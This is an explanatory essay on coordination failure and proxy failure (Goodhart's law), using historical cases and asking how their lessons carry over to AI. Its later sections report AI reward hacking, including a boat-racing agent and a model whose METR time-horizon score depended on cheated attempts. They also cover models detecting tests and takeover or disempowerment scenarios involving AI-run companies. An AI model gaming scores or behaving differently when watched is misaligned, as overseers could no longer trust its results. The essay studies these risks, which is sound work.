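The blog Nintil objected that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and argued that niceness could win if he assumed they were 95 per cent selfish.

In the lake example, a farmer who is 95 per cent selfish, valuing a dollar to another farmer at 5 cents, would still leave his filter off. Running it costs him $299 a month, after subtracting the benefit to his own farm, and gives the other 999 farms $1 each. Their gain is worth about $50 to him. He would have to value each of their dollars at about 30 cents to run the filter.

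Other arguments on Nintil don't depend on the percentage. People usually deal with the same neighbours repeatedly, which gives them a reason to cooperate, as in Skyrms's repeated game. In the electric-shock society, a family could agree over dinner that the rules were absurd, then talk to friends one at a time until nobody was afraid of the rules. Rival companies can merge, as the makers of PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com did in 2000 when both feared a financial crash. Manufacturers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel to cut production in an orderly way as demand fell, though cartel members usually cooperate at their customers' expense, which makes this example less encouraging.

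Some of Alexander's examples of Moloch may not be coordination failures. Nintil suggests that if sweatshop owners don't much care about their workers, unsafe buildings reflect the owners' preferences. Early farmers who ate badly may not have known what a good diet was. The podcast Very Bad Wizards raised the possibility that Alexander had also neglected Joe Henrich and Robert Frank, who study how culture and emotions help people cooperate.

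These replies don't refute the reasoning in the lake example, but they make real cases like it seem rarer. We can't tell how rare from Alexander's examples, because he chose them to show competition going wrong.

### One mechanism for offices and spiders

John and colleagues make a narrower claim about proxy failure only. They argue that economists, biologists and computer scientists have given different names to the same phenomenon. Their mechanism requires a goal, an imperfect measure of it, and rewards or selection based on the measure. Together these create pressure that tends to make the measure a worse guide to the goal.

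One study they cite concerns spiders whose males court females with a gift, normally food wrapped in silk. Some males wrap something worthless instead. The parcel is the proxy, and the food is what the female needs. No spider has to understand the deception for it to spread. A male that wins a mate with a worthless parcel gives up no food, and natural selection favours the habit if his sons inherit it.

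John and colleagues also point out that proxy failure is often partial, and the spiders suggest one reason. If nearly every parcel were empty, females that ignored parcels would do better, and males would then gain nothing by wrapping them. An employer can likewise stop paying for a metric that has become uninformative. A proxy may therefore settle at a point where it is less informative than before but still worth using.

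This mechanism explains both the call centre and the spider's parcel, but not Hardin's pasture. A herder knows exactly how many cows he has and what they are worth to him, so there is no proxy that the pressure could distort.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Proxy failure may itself be several phenomena. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in the institute's *New paper* (2018) that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it.

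*Regressional* failure occurs because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for luck. Central banks ran this risk when they targeted the measure of money with the best track record.

*Extremal* failure occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not beyond it. In a normal year, a Soviet province that delivered more meat was probably raising more animals. In Riazan's meat campaign, farms slaughtered their herds to meet the target, so high deliveries signalled coming shortages instead.

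In *causal* failure, the authority's own action breaks the link. A planner may use wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but enough windmills in one place will slow the wind. The British equation for M3, which failed after the Bank of England changed how it controlled credit, is a reasonably good example.

*Adversarial* failure requires other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the cobra story, which they call "supposed", but the rat farmers of Hanoi are a better-documented example.

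The same act can belong to two of these categories. If a teacher running her own class changes the marks, Manheim and Garrabrant count this as causal failure, because she has spoiled her own measure. If the school board judges her by those marks, they count it as adversarial failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of programs that score language models' answers, also links two categories by treating causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. For example, long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are longer, but a system that selects for length will get longer answers that are no better.

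### What a score of 3 is worth

Regressional failure is the simplest of the four and does the least damage. Suppose a ministry scores its schools. Let *G* be how far a school's true quality lies above or below average, and let *E* be the error in its score, so that the score is *M* = *G* + *E*. Both follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neither depends on the other. The expected quality of a school with score *m* is then

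*m* × variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of *E*) = *m*/2

A school that scores 3 therefore has an expected quality of 1.5, because quality and error have the same spread and so, on average, each contributes half of the score. A school with a quality of 1.5 is still better than 93 per cent of the others. A school that scored 6 would have an expected quality of 3, so under these assumptions selecting for a higher score always raises expected quality.

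Manheim and Garrabrant say that this failure cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, calls it the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes's rule. Both are right, because the ministry cannot help selecting partly for luck but can work out how much to discount the scores. Discounting can also change which school it chooses. Suppose a second school scores 2.5, but in a longer inspection whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its expected quality is 2.5 × 1/(1 + 0.25), or 2, so it is the better choice.

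### When harder selection stops helping

The good news depends on errors following a normal curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Many real errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that huge ones are much more common than under a normal curve.

Typing mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose one school record in 1,000 contains a mistake that adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to the score, and the ministry always picks the school with the highest score. The table shows the expected quality of the school it picks.

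| Number of schools to choose from | Normal errors only | With rare typing mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

Among 100 schools there is usually no typing mistake, so the top score is evidence of a good school. Among 10,000 there are about ten mistakes, and the school with the largest one almost certainly wins. That school is as likely to be bad as good, so the ministry has searched a hundred times as many schools and done no better than picking one at random.

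*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on how common very large errors are. It calls the law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. The typing mistakes illustrate the weak law, because they have nothing to do with a school's quality. If bad schools were more likely to have inflated scores, say because their heads had faked them, the top scorer would on average be worse than a school picked at random. Models that assume independent errors therefore leave out much of what happens when people cheat. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the law formally without that assumption.

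### Several optimisers at once

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) adds five kinds of failure that require at least two optimisers. Coordination failure is one of them, so the paper puts it in the same family as proxy failure.

In *accidental steering*, several parties together push a system past a limit that none of them would reach alone. If a fish stock collapses when the total catch passes 100 tons, five fleets that take 25 tons each will destroy it, although each sees only its own catch. Two pricing programs on Amazon once reacted to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

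Manheim uses *coordination failure* to mean that parties clash although their goals are compatible. Scientists may all want good research, but they compete for a fixed pool of grants, and they sometimes put so much effort into applications that the result is a net loss.

In the other three, one party exploits another's optimiser. It can steer the system so that a rival's calculations work against the rival, as when the energy company Enron legally profited from electricity markets that set prices by a known formula. An owner of power plants in such a market can time maintenance to move the price. A party can also feed a rival false or selective evidence, such as fake reviews, or tamper directly with the system the rival relies on.

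Manheim traces all five to one cause, each party's incomplete picture of what the others will do. That fits the five fleets if they want the stock to survive, since they would stop at 20 tons each once they knew the total. But each fish farmer would still do better without a filter even if they could all predict one another perfectly. So the explanation leaves out the social dilemma, the central case of coordination failure.

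A model from Oliver Braganza's work on what he calls proxyeconomics combines coordination failure and proxy failure. As Manheim describes it, each agent tries to beat the others on a proxy measure while also caring about a shared social goal. Agents can develop new practices, and these can combine to subvert the goal.

### A perfect measure or a binding agreement?

One way to tell the two failures apart is to imagine two changes to a historical case. In the first, a perfect measure of the goal replaces the old proxy, and nothing else changes. In the second, the people involved can make a binding agreement but know only what they knew at the time.

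| Case | Would a perfect measure have prevented the failure? | Would a binding agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Polluted lake | No, the farmers already knew what they were losing | Yes, if it covered all the farms |
| English eye hospital | Probably, since it would have included follow-up appointments | Probably not, since no rival forced the hospital to delay them |
| Call centre that dismisses its slowest agents | Yes | Partly, if the agents agreed to slow down together |

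The first two cases show that each failure can occur without the other, which is good evidence that they are different. The call centre shows why people confuse them. Its agents chase a bad measure, and competing to keep their jobs makes them chase it harder.

The test works only if the two changes, better measurement and a binding agreement, stay separate. A village that could measure all the harm from an extra cow and charge the owner for it would have no overgrazing. But measurement alone would not prevent overgrazing, because somebody also needs the power to charge, which a binding agreement provides.

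Fixing one failure can also leave the other in place. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", a single power that would act for human values and end destructive competition. The Soviet economy had central planners, but its farms still destroyed their herds to meet a target. A ruler without rivals can stop people from ruining a lake, but if that ruler relies on a bad measure, they can impose it on everyone.

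Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are harder to classify. Banks combined thousands of home loans into bonds, and rating agencies graded how safe each bond was. Many investors relied on the top grade, AAA, instead of examining the loans. When American house prices fell, many AAA mortgage bonds proved much riskier than their grade implied.

A rating is a proxy for safety, and more than one of the four mechanisms could have made the ratings less accurate. Agencies estimated the risks largely from years in which house prices had not fallen across the whole country, which is an extremal problem. Banks could also adjust a bundle of loans until it just qualified for AAA, which is an adversarial problem.

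But the bank that issued a bond also paid for its rating and could choose the agency. Suppose two agencies earn 5 each when both are strict. If one becomes lenient, it wins most of the business and earns 8, while the other earns 1. If both are lenient, they share the business again, but each loses 2 through damage to its reputation and earns 3. Each agency earns more by being lenient whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were strict than if both were lenient. So an agency that discovered a perfect measure would have lost customers by using it.

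An agreement among the agencies to stay strict would have removed that pressure without correcting the estimates. They could have kept to it and still given AAA ratings to bonds that failed when house prices fell. Preventing the failure may therefore have required both a better measure and an agreement.

These invented payoffs assume that the agencies expected to suffer for bad ratings. If they expected to keep the fees and escape most of the blame, they were not in a coordination failure, because they would not have preferred a different outcome. Their internal records would help distinguish the explanations. Evidence that analysts believed their ratings would suggest a bad measure, while evidence that they doubted the ratings but feared losing clients would suggest competition.

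### Companies run by AI

Two AI researchers had much the same disagreement about an imagined future. Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March 2021. In its main story, companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that automate less fall behind. Eventually software and robots do nearly everything, and the automated companies trade with one another too fast for boards or regulators to follow. For years they supply people with cheap goods. But their objective is roughly to maximise production, and in the end they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

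Critch told several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. He recommended making that competition less intense and building systems that strongly prefer human survival, and thought both were arguably necessary.

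Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what their users want), replied that the story depends on misaligned systems, because each company is supposed to serve its shareholders, yet the shareholders end up dead. An aligned AI chief executive would explain to the board what was happening and work to secure food and oxygen. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story do not care about their owners, because they know they could do much better for them.

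Critch answered that the boards give up control gradually. Regular meetings to check what the software is doing make a company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the software to carry on without these checks. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they cannot reach an agreement. Christiano was not persuaded, because he thought a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

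This disagreement is partly about words. Critch would call a system highly aligned if it obeyed its board's instruction to go faster, and Christiano would not. More substantially, they also disagreed about how much a company loses by continuing to look after people.

Christiano thought it loses very little. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income when the average is 99 per cent would see their share of the world's wealth fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by only about a third, which helps his case. Critch replied that small advantages add up, and that each step could be too small to provoke regulators. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that competing cultures would gradually lose control of their technology this century until it caused human extinction, and at most about a 3 per cent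 chance that a single system would take over the world.

Carl Shulman, another participant, argued that a few governments have the power to stop such a race, and that honest AI advisers would warn them in time. If he is right, solving the alignment problem would do much to solve the coordination problem. They would still be separate problems, because a government that has been warned may not do enough. Canada's fisheries minister had a fairly good warning about the cod in 1989 and still set the quota too high.

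### What would count against a general theory?

A category that includes pastures, call centres, spiders and imaginary companies may be too broad to predict anything. Alexander's argument explains cases where competition destroys something valuable, but when competition does not, he can appeal to exceptions he allows, such as spare resources or people who manage to coordinate. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* acknowledges that industries have sometimes competed to improve safety. The mechanism that John and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, because a pressure that only tends to spoil a measure is compatible with almost any result. It fits the nonexistent potatoes of Ovruch as well as the English hospitals, which really did treat patients sooner.

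A theory can be broad and still yield predictions. Natural selection applies to every living thing, and biologists get predictions from it by adding facts about particular species. Researchers could do the same with a general theory of proxies if they specified in advance how large the errors are, who gains from a higher score and how easily those people can fake one.

The narrower explanations already make different predictions. People in a coordination failure should welcome an enforceable limit that binds everybody, whereas people who profit from gaming a target should resist a better measure. High scores that are partly luck should fall on a second test even when nobody has cheated, but if the scores come from cheating, the fall should be concentrated among the cheats. Chicago's retests in 2002 allowed this comparison. Scores fell mainly in the classes with suspicious answers, so luck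 cannot explain much of the large gains in other classes.

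## When does a lesson from human institutions carry over to AI?

The herders, teachers and Soviet managers in the historical cases were all people. Anyone who uses those cases to predict what AI will do is arguing by analogy, which means inferring from the known similarities between two things that they are also alike in some other way. The analogy is closer for predictions about the companies and governments that build AI, which are human institutions much like those in the cases, than for predictions about the AI systems themselves, which differ from people in many more ways.

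### Similarities, differences and unknowns

The philosopher Mary Hesse explained how such arguments work in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Physicists once pictured a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. The known similarities, such as that both balls and molecules move and collide, form the *positive analogy*. Known differences, such as the colours that only the balls have, form the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of the properties of billiard balls that molecules may or may not share, and physicists can look there for new predictions.

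Suppose the owner of the invented call centre replaces the agents with a program trained to close as many calls as possible. Both the agents and the program are under pressure to raise the count, but the program does not need to earn a living. We don't yet know whether the program will also learn to hang up on customers, so for now that behaviour belongs to the neutral analogy.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, used a version of this scheme to compare companies with programs that learn from data. Both pursue a reward, such as profit or a score, within limits, so they often end up exactly at a limit. If a factory earns a profit of 100*q* − *q*² from making *q* tons of a chemical, its profit is highest at 50 tons. If the law allows only 30, the factory will make exactly 30. If the chemical becomes dangerous at 28 tons, the factory will do harm while obeying the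 law.

A program that maximises the same formula under the same limit will also choose 30. This lesson carries over easily because the arithmetic is the same for a board of directors as for a program. It applies only when the limit is lower than what the factory would otherwise choose, since a legal limit of 60 tons would leave the factory at 50. LaCroix and Bengio cite corporate lobbying as evidence that many laws do constrain what companies would otherwise do.

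Their main conclusion is less secure. LaCroix and Bengio infer that regulators should rely less on precise rules and more on broad principles that people interpret, because programs that learn from examples have beaten programs built from handwritten rules at tasks such as translation. They acknowledge that they have not listed any differences between the two fields, and some seem important. A company with good lawyers will argue that whatever it does satisfies the principle, and translation programs face no such opposition. Translation programs also learn from millions of examples, while a court may see only a handful of cases. Broad principles may still leave companies fewer loopholes, as LaCroix and Bengio argue, but the success of translation programs is weak evidence for that.

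They also quote guidelines from the philosopher Paul Bartha, who says that similarities strengthen an analogy and differences weaken it, but that their relevance to the conclusion matters too. Relevance can easily outweigh the number of similarities. A whale resembles a fish in its shape, fins and habitat, but whether it can breathe under water depends on whether it has gills.

### What one must already know

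To know that a mechanism carries over to a new system, one must already know something about that system. But someone who knew enough about it to be certain would not need the historical case. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the "extrapolator's circle" in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the steps where they are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on nuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so toxicologists had to decide which animal was the better guide to humans. The liver turns aflatoxin into a compound that damages DNA, and mice have an enzyme that quickly neutralises this compound. Human livers are more like rat livers at that step, so toxicologists could conclude that rats were the better guide without testing aflatoxin on people.

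The same approach works for the call centre. Human agents who hang up to raise their count must first discover that hanging up counts as closing a call, and then find it easier than solving the problem. A program that learns by trial and error could go through the same steps without wanting anything, because training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score. If the program has no way of ending a call, though, it can't game the count this way. The owner can check the design for this, then compare calls closed with problems solved in a few hundred trial conversations. The history of human call centres is useful here because it suggests these checks.

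It is harder to judge whether a lesson from human institutions carries over to an AI system that does not exist yet. Researchers can test today's systems, but applying the results to a much more capable system ten years from now is another extrapolation.

### Contracts with gaps

AI designers often train a system with a *reward function*, a formula that scores what the system does. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts between people. A contract might set a price of $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday but not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Almost all contracts have gaps like these, and economists call such contracts incomplete.

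Contracts and reward functions have gaps for many of the same reasons. People cannot think of everything, and writing down every possibility takes too long. They may also prefer to wait until they know more. Some contract terms are useless because no court could check whether anyone had broken them, just as some rewards are useless because no known training method can teach them. These parallels are convincing because people who write reward functions have much the same limits as people who write contracts. The parallel is weaker for gaps that come from bargaining. A seller may keep quiet about a problem to get a better price, but designers do not usually bargain with a program over its reward.

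People cope with gaps in contracts much better than a simple program does with gaps in its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A human worker paid per box walks around the vase, because she knows that her employer could charge her for breaking it or dismiss her, and because she would feel bad about it.

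Incomplete contracts have long worked because courts, reputations and consciences fill their gaps, so their success is a poor reason for confidence in incomplete reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will also need some way to consult human norms. A fixed rule against breaking vases would not be enough for a robot carrying boxes, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that somebody urgently needs.

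Language models have since narrowed this difference because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. They can usually explain why a worker should not break a vase. But they may not act on that knowledge when breaking the vase would earn more reward, just as an employee may steal despite knowing that it is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model to a self-driving car. Rewarding the car for arriving quickly is easy, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is hard, so they suggest weakening the reward for speed. The teacher in the earlier example neglected writing because the extra arithmetic tired her. A car does not get tired, but it still arrives later if it stops to let someone merge. The lesson therefore carries over when two tasks directly conflict, but not when fatigue was the only link between them.

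### When a program does the job

Programs differ from employees in several other ways, and each difference can make a historical lesson less relevant or more worrying.

Programs can act much faster than people. Schools, factories and governments often discover their mistakes through complaints, inspections or elections, which take months or years. A program that makes thousands of decisions an hour could do great damage in that time. But an afternoon of testing may also reveal a problem in the program that would take years to show up in a school district.

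Programs are also easy to copy. Suppose each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to falsify records. About ten will be willing, and almost never more than 25. Now suppose a single program has a 1 per cent chance of having the same flaw, and a company runs 1,000 copies of it. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the copies has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases, but an institution designed to catch a few dishonest employees may not survive if all 1,000 are dishonest at once.

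AI systems might coordinate more easily if they are copies of one another. If ten copies of one program managed the ten herds on the invented pasture, and all had the same information, they would probably make the same choice. A program that took this into account would not add a cow, because the others would add one too. Programs from rival companies would have less reason to expect one another to make the same choice.

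Rewards can affect an AI system differently from an employee because training changes the system itself. A teacher who changes students' test answers to earn a bonus has no reason to continue once the bonus ends. An AI system that learned to game a reward during training could keep doing so after the reward is gone. Training might also instil honesty more reliably than any employer can.

Programs are easier to study than institutions in some respects. Researchers can save a copy of a program, run it a thousand times and change one detail each time, while nobody can rerun the Soviet meat campaign with a lower target. But the results apply to real use only if the program behaves the same way there as it does in tests. Bommasani and colleagues mention evidence that AI models can often detect when they are being tested.

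Finally, a program has no body or family to look after. That removes some motives for gaming, but it may also remove some checks on harm in human institutions, such as the grumbling that probably exposed the tank factory at Cheliabinsk. A program that learned from human writing might imitate human selfishness, human conscience or neither, so this difference belongs to the neutral analogy for now.

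### Thirteen dangers and their precedents

James Miller lists thirteen ways in which a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, could go wrong, and pairs them with harms that have already happened. For example, he illustrates the danger of a more capable group taking control with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, the Norman conquest of England and the rise of the East India Company. He wants to answer people who dismiss such dangers as fearmongering because no superintelligent AI has ever existed.

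The catalogue answers that dismissal. It supports existence claims, since small groups with better organisation or weapons have taken over much larger societies. It cannot support a frequency claim, because it does not count the small expeditions that failed or the stronger groups that left their neighbours alone. Most entries are a single paragraph, which is too short to rule out rival explanations and establish a mechanism claim. For example, smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies also contributed greatly to the Aztecs' defeat.

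The most important claim here is that the lesson of the conquests carries over to AI, and adding more conquests does little to support it. The conquerors were all people who wanted land, wealth or status. If those desires explain the conquests, twenty examples are no better than one as evidence about a program that may not have those desires.

Precedents from very different systems are more useful. Miller also lists cancer, in which a tumour draws blood supply to itself and evades the immune system. Cells don't want power, so finding the same pattern in tumours and empires suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on human psychology. Tumours evolve through competition among cells, though, so a researcher would still need to know whether AI training is similar enough for the pattern to carry over.

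### Institutions that needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and economies have served ordinary people as well as they have partly because they depended on them. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and companies needed workers and customers, so people could put pressure on them by striking, refusing to fight or spending their money elsewhere.

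If AI systems do most of this work, institutions will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues think people could then gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power. Losses in one area could add to losses in the others. For instance, companies that no longer depend on human workers could use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect people.

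Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the historical premise, because a government funded by oil needs its people's taxes less. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared countries around the world and found that oil wealth tended to make them less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) objected that oil countries might have been undemocratic anyway. It compared countries with their own past over a much longer period and did not find that growing dependence on oil had made them less democratic. Together, the two studies give the premise only mixed support.

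Serfdom and slavery complicate the premise that being needed protects people, because landowners needed serfs and slaves and still treated them terribly. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that a shortage of workers can itself give landowners a reason to tie people to the land, since free workers could demand high wages. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. This narrower premise still leaves the worry about AI in place, because people gain nothing by withholding work that a machine would do instead.

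One reply is that people could own the machines and live on the profits, while their votes protect their property. Norway suggests this is possible, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it was already a stable democracy when the oil arrived, and its government still needed Norwegians to run the country. Christiano made another reply to Critch, that truly aligned AI systems would warn their owners. This works only if the owners can still act on the warning.

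Societies do look after many people who do no paid work, including the very old and the severely disabled, so affection and law can protect people whom the economy does not need. But those laws have so far existed in societies that depended on most of their other members, so history does not show whether they would last if almost nobody were needed. Even the richest oil states have relied on people to serve as soldiers and police.

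### Ten to the power of an average

Some researchers have tried to compare AI with past coordination problems numerically. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proposed a "Tragedy Index" based on five conditions:

1. Several independent parties make their own decisions.
2. Each can hold back or push ahead, and pushing ahead harms the others.
3. Pushing ahead pays better whatever the others do.
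4. All would be better off if everyone held back.
5. Nobody can easily enforce an agreement.

For each of ten problems, Dasdan rated how strongly each of the five conditions applied, from low to extreme. A low rating counts as 10, medium as 100, high as 1,000 and extreme as 10,000. A problem's index is the geometric mean of its five numbers. If the ratings are numbered from 1 to 4 instead, the index is 10 to the power of their average.

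| Problem | Ratings for the five conditions | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing transformative AI | 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3.6 | 3,981 |
| Climate change | 3, 3, 2, 4, 3 | 3.0 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear security | 1, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3.0 | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | 4, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 1,000 |
| Hockey players not wearing helmets | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 16 |

Dasdan concludes that governing AI is "orders of magnitude" harder than the other severe cases. But AI's score of 3,981 is only about four times climate change's 1,000, which is less than one order of magnitude. Even that factor of four comes mostly from the choice of scale, which Dasdan admits is somewhat arbitrary. If each step up in the ratings doubled the difficulty instead of multiplying it by ten, AI would score about 12 and climate change 8.

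The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, and lowering AI's three extreme ratings to high would be enough to give it the same score as climate change. Dasdan rates enforcement as extremely difficult because companies can copy and hide software, but also suggests that tracking computer chips could make verification partly possible. The extreme ratings are for AI that reaches or exceeds human-level intelligence. Dasdan gives competition over current AI a score of about 1,000, but the ratings listed for it produce about 1,585.

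To validate the five conditions, Dasdan checked them against eight well-known coordination problems and found that all eight met every condition. But Dasdan chose these problems because economists and political scientists already regarded them as coordination failures, which is selection on the outcome. One of the eight, the bank run, does not meet the third condition, because a depositor gains by rushing to withdraw money only if others are likely to do the same. It is closer to Skyrms's stag hunt.

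Dasdan also cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how fast an arms race can grow between countries already at war, but it is weak evidence about whether countries at peace could agree to limit AI.

Dasdan states that the framework would be proved wrong if, among other things, major developers voluntarily stopped advancing AI capabilities for at least a year and outsiders could verify the pause. The index itself needs a different test. Researchers could ask raters who do not know the outcomes to score many past coordination problems, including successes such as the Montreal Protocol. If the index measures difficulty, countries should have solved the low-scoring problems more often.

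### Warheads, worms and cigarettes

Nuclear weapons are one of the most common comparisons in writing about AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the first years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international agreements, and the regulation of nuclear power stations.

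Several of the lessons concern people and governments more than technology. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project despite its strict security. He concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that a secret lead over their rivals will give them time for it later. This lesson carries over fairly well, because AI laboratories also entrust their secrets to people whom a rival could bribe, persuade or hack.

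The Baruch Plan was an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one study in Hatz's review, because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study warns that rivals will distrust any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software with many ordinary uses, that private companies develop it, and that governments do not agree about its dangers the way they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without being close, because nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches may fail, and makes ambitious proposals seem less absurd.

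Hatz is right about ambitious proposals, since a plan from 1946 can give someone an idea even if the technology is completely different. But warnings require the two cases to be more alike than Hatz allows. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if today's governments would react to unequal terms much as Stalin's did. Researchers who conclude that an international nuclear inspectorate would be a poor model for AI because software is hard to monitor are relying mostly on evidence about software.

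The review's sample may also be biased towards the analogy. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not study the nuclear case closely enough. A work whose author found no lessons in the comparison would therefore probably have been excluded.

Researchers who agree on a comparison can still disagree about what follows from it. Some want to monitor advanced computer chips much as inspectors look for uranium. Mauricio Baker, whose study is among the 43, thinks this could make checking an AI treaty about as manageable as nuclear verification has been, if governments prepare for it. Others point out that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, which is not true of a bomb. More nuclear history will not settle these questions, because they are about chips and software.

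Bommasani and colleagues used several comparisons in their California report and looked in each for moments when regulation could have changed the result. One comparison was the internet, which engineers first designed for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, released a program meant to count the connected machines, but it copied itself out of control and infected 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses long before, but many remained as the internet grew.

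Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should build safety into AI early, before bad choices become too hard to reverse. The internet's design was hard to change because millions of machines relied on the same conventions. Companies replace AI models much more often, so a flaw in one model may not last. The lesson applies better where many companies depend on a shared standard, such as a common way for AI programs to exchange instructions. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release than the internet's designers had.

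Their figures for the cost of the internet's weak security are also hard to reconcile. They say it costs the United States "millions of dollars annually", but put consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of national income, which would be at least $200 billion a year.

The California report also covers successes, including pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, but more briefly than the failures, on the grounds that their lessons take less space to explain. Legislators might have learned more from a longer account of how those rules came to work.

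The tobacco case transfers more easily than the internet case. Cigarette companies knew more than their customers about the dangers of smoking and drowned out independent research. Bommasani and colleagues use this to argue for outside testing of AI and legal protection for whistleblowers. The lesson applies to any company that can profit by hiding what it knows about a product's dangers. Investigators can find out whether an AI company is in that position by comparing its internal test results with what it publishes, without knowing whether an AI system thinks like a person.

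## Have AI systems and AI companies behaved as the historical cases suggest?

By 2026 researchers could watch how AI systems respond to targets or share a resource, rather than guess from human cases. There was also some evidence of how AI companies behave in a race. The two general claims drawn from history can therefore be treated as predictions, as long as it is clear what would count against them.

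The claim about targets predicts that AI systems under strong pressure to score well will earn some of their scores by means that do not serve the goal. It would be weakened if independent checks repeatedly showed that high-scoring systems were as good as their scores implied. The claim about groups predicts that AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) and AI companies will overuse what they share, even when all of them would prefer restraint. Evidence against it would be agents that preserve a resource although each would gain by taking more, or a company that gives up something valuable while its rivals do not. Failure is not certain under either claim, so a single exception refutes neither, but a long run of exceptions would make the historical cases a poor guide to AI.

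### Scores that models did not earn

In 2023 most of the evidence about AI systems and targets came from games. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a collection of more than 70 cases in which an AI system did what its objective literally specified but not what its designers intended. In one, a program that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game earned more points by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire than by finishing the race. No case had been catastrophic, but some systems in real use had done harm. For example, a program from 2019 used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their care and the program rated them as healthier than they were.

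The later evidence comes from much more capable systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours under the strictest scoring and more than 270 hours under the most lenient.

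Cheating explains only part of the score. METR's January 2026 table put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours). Even 11.3 hours therefore suggests real improvement, although METR did not consider its June figures robust. Similarly, the small bonus at the invented call centre inflated the count but still helped customers.

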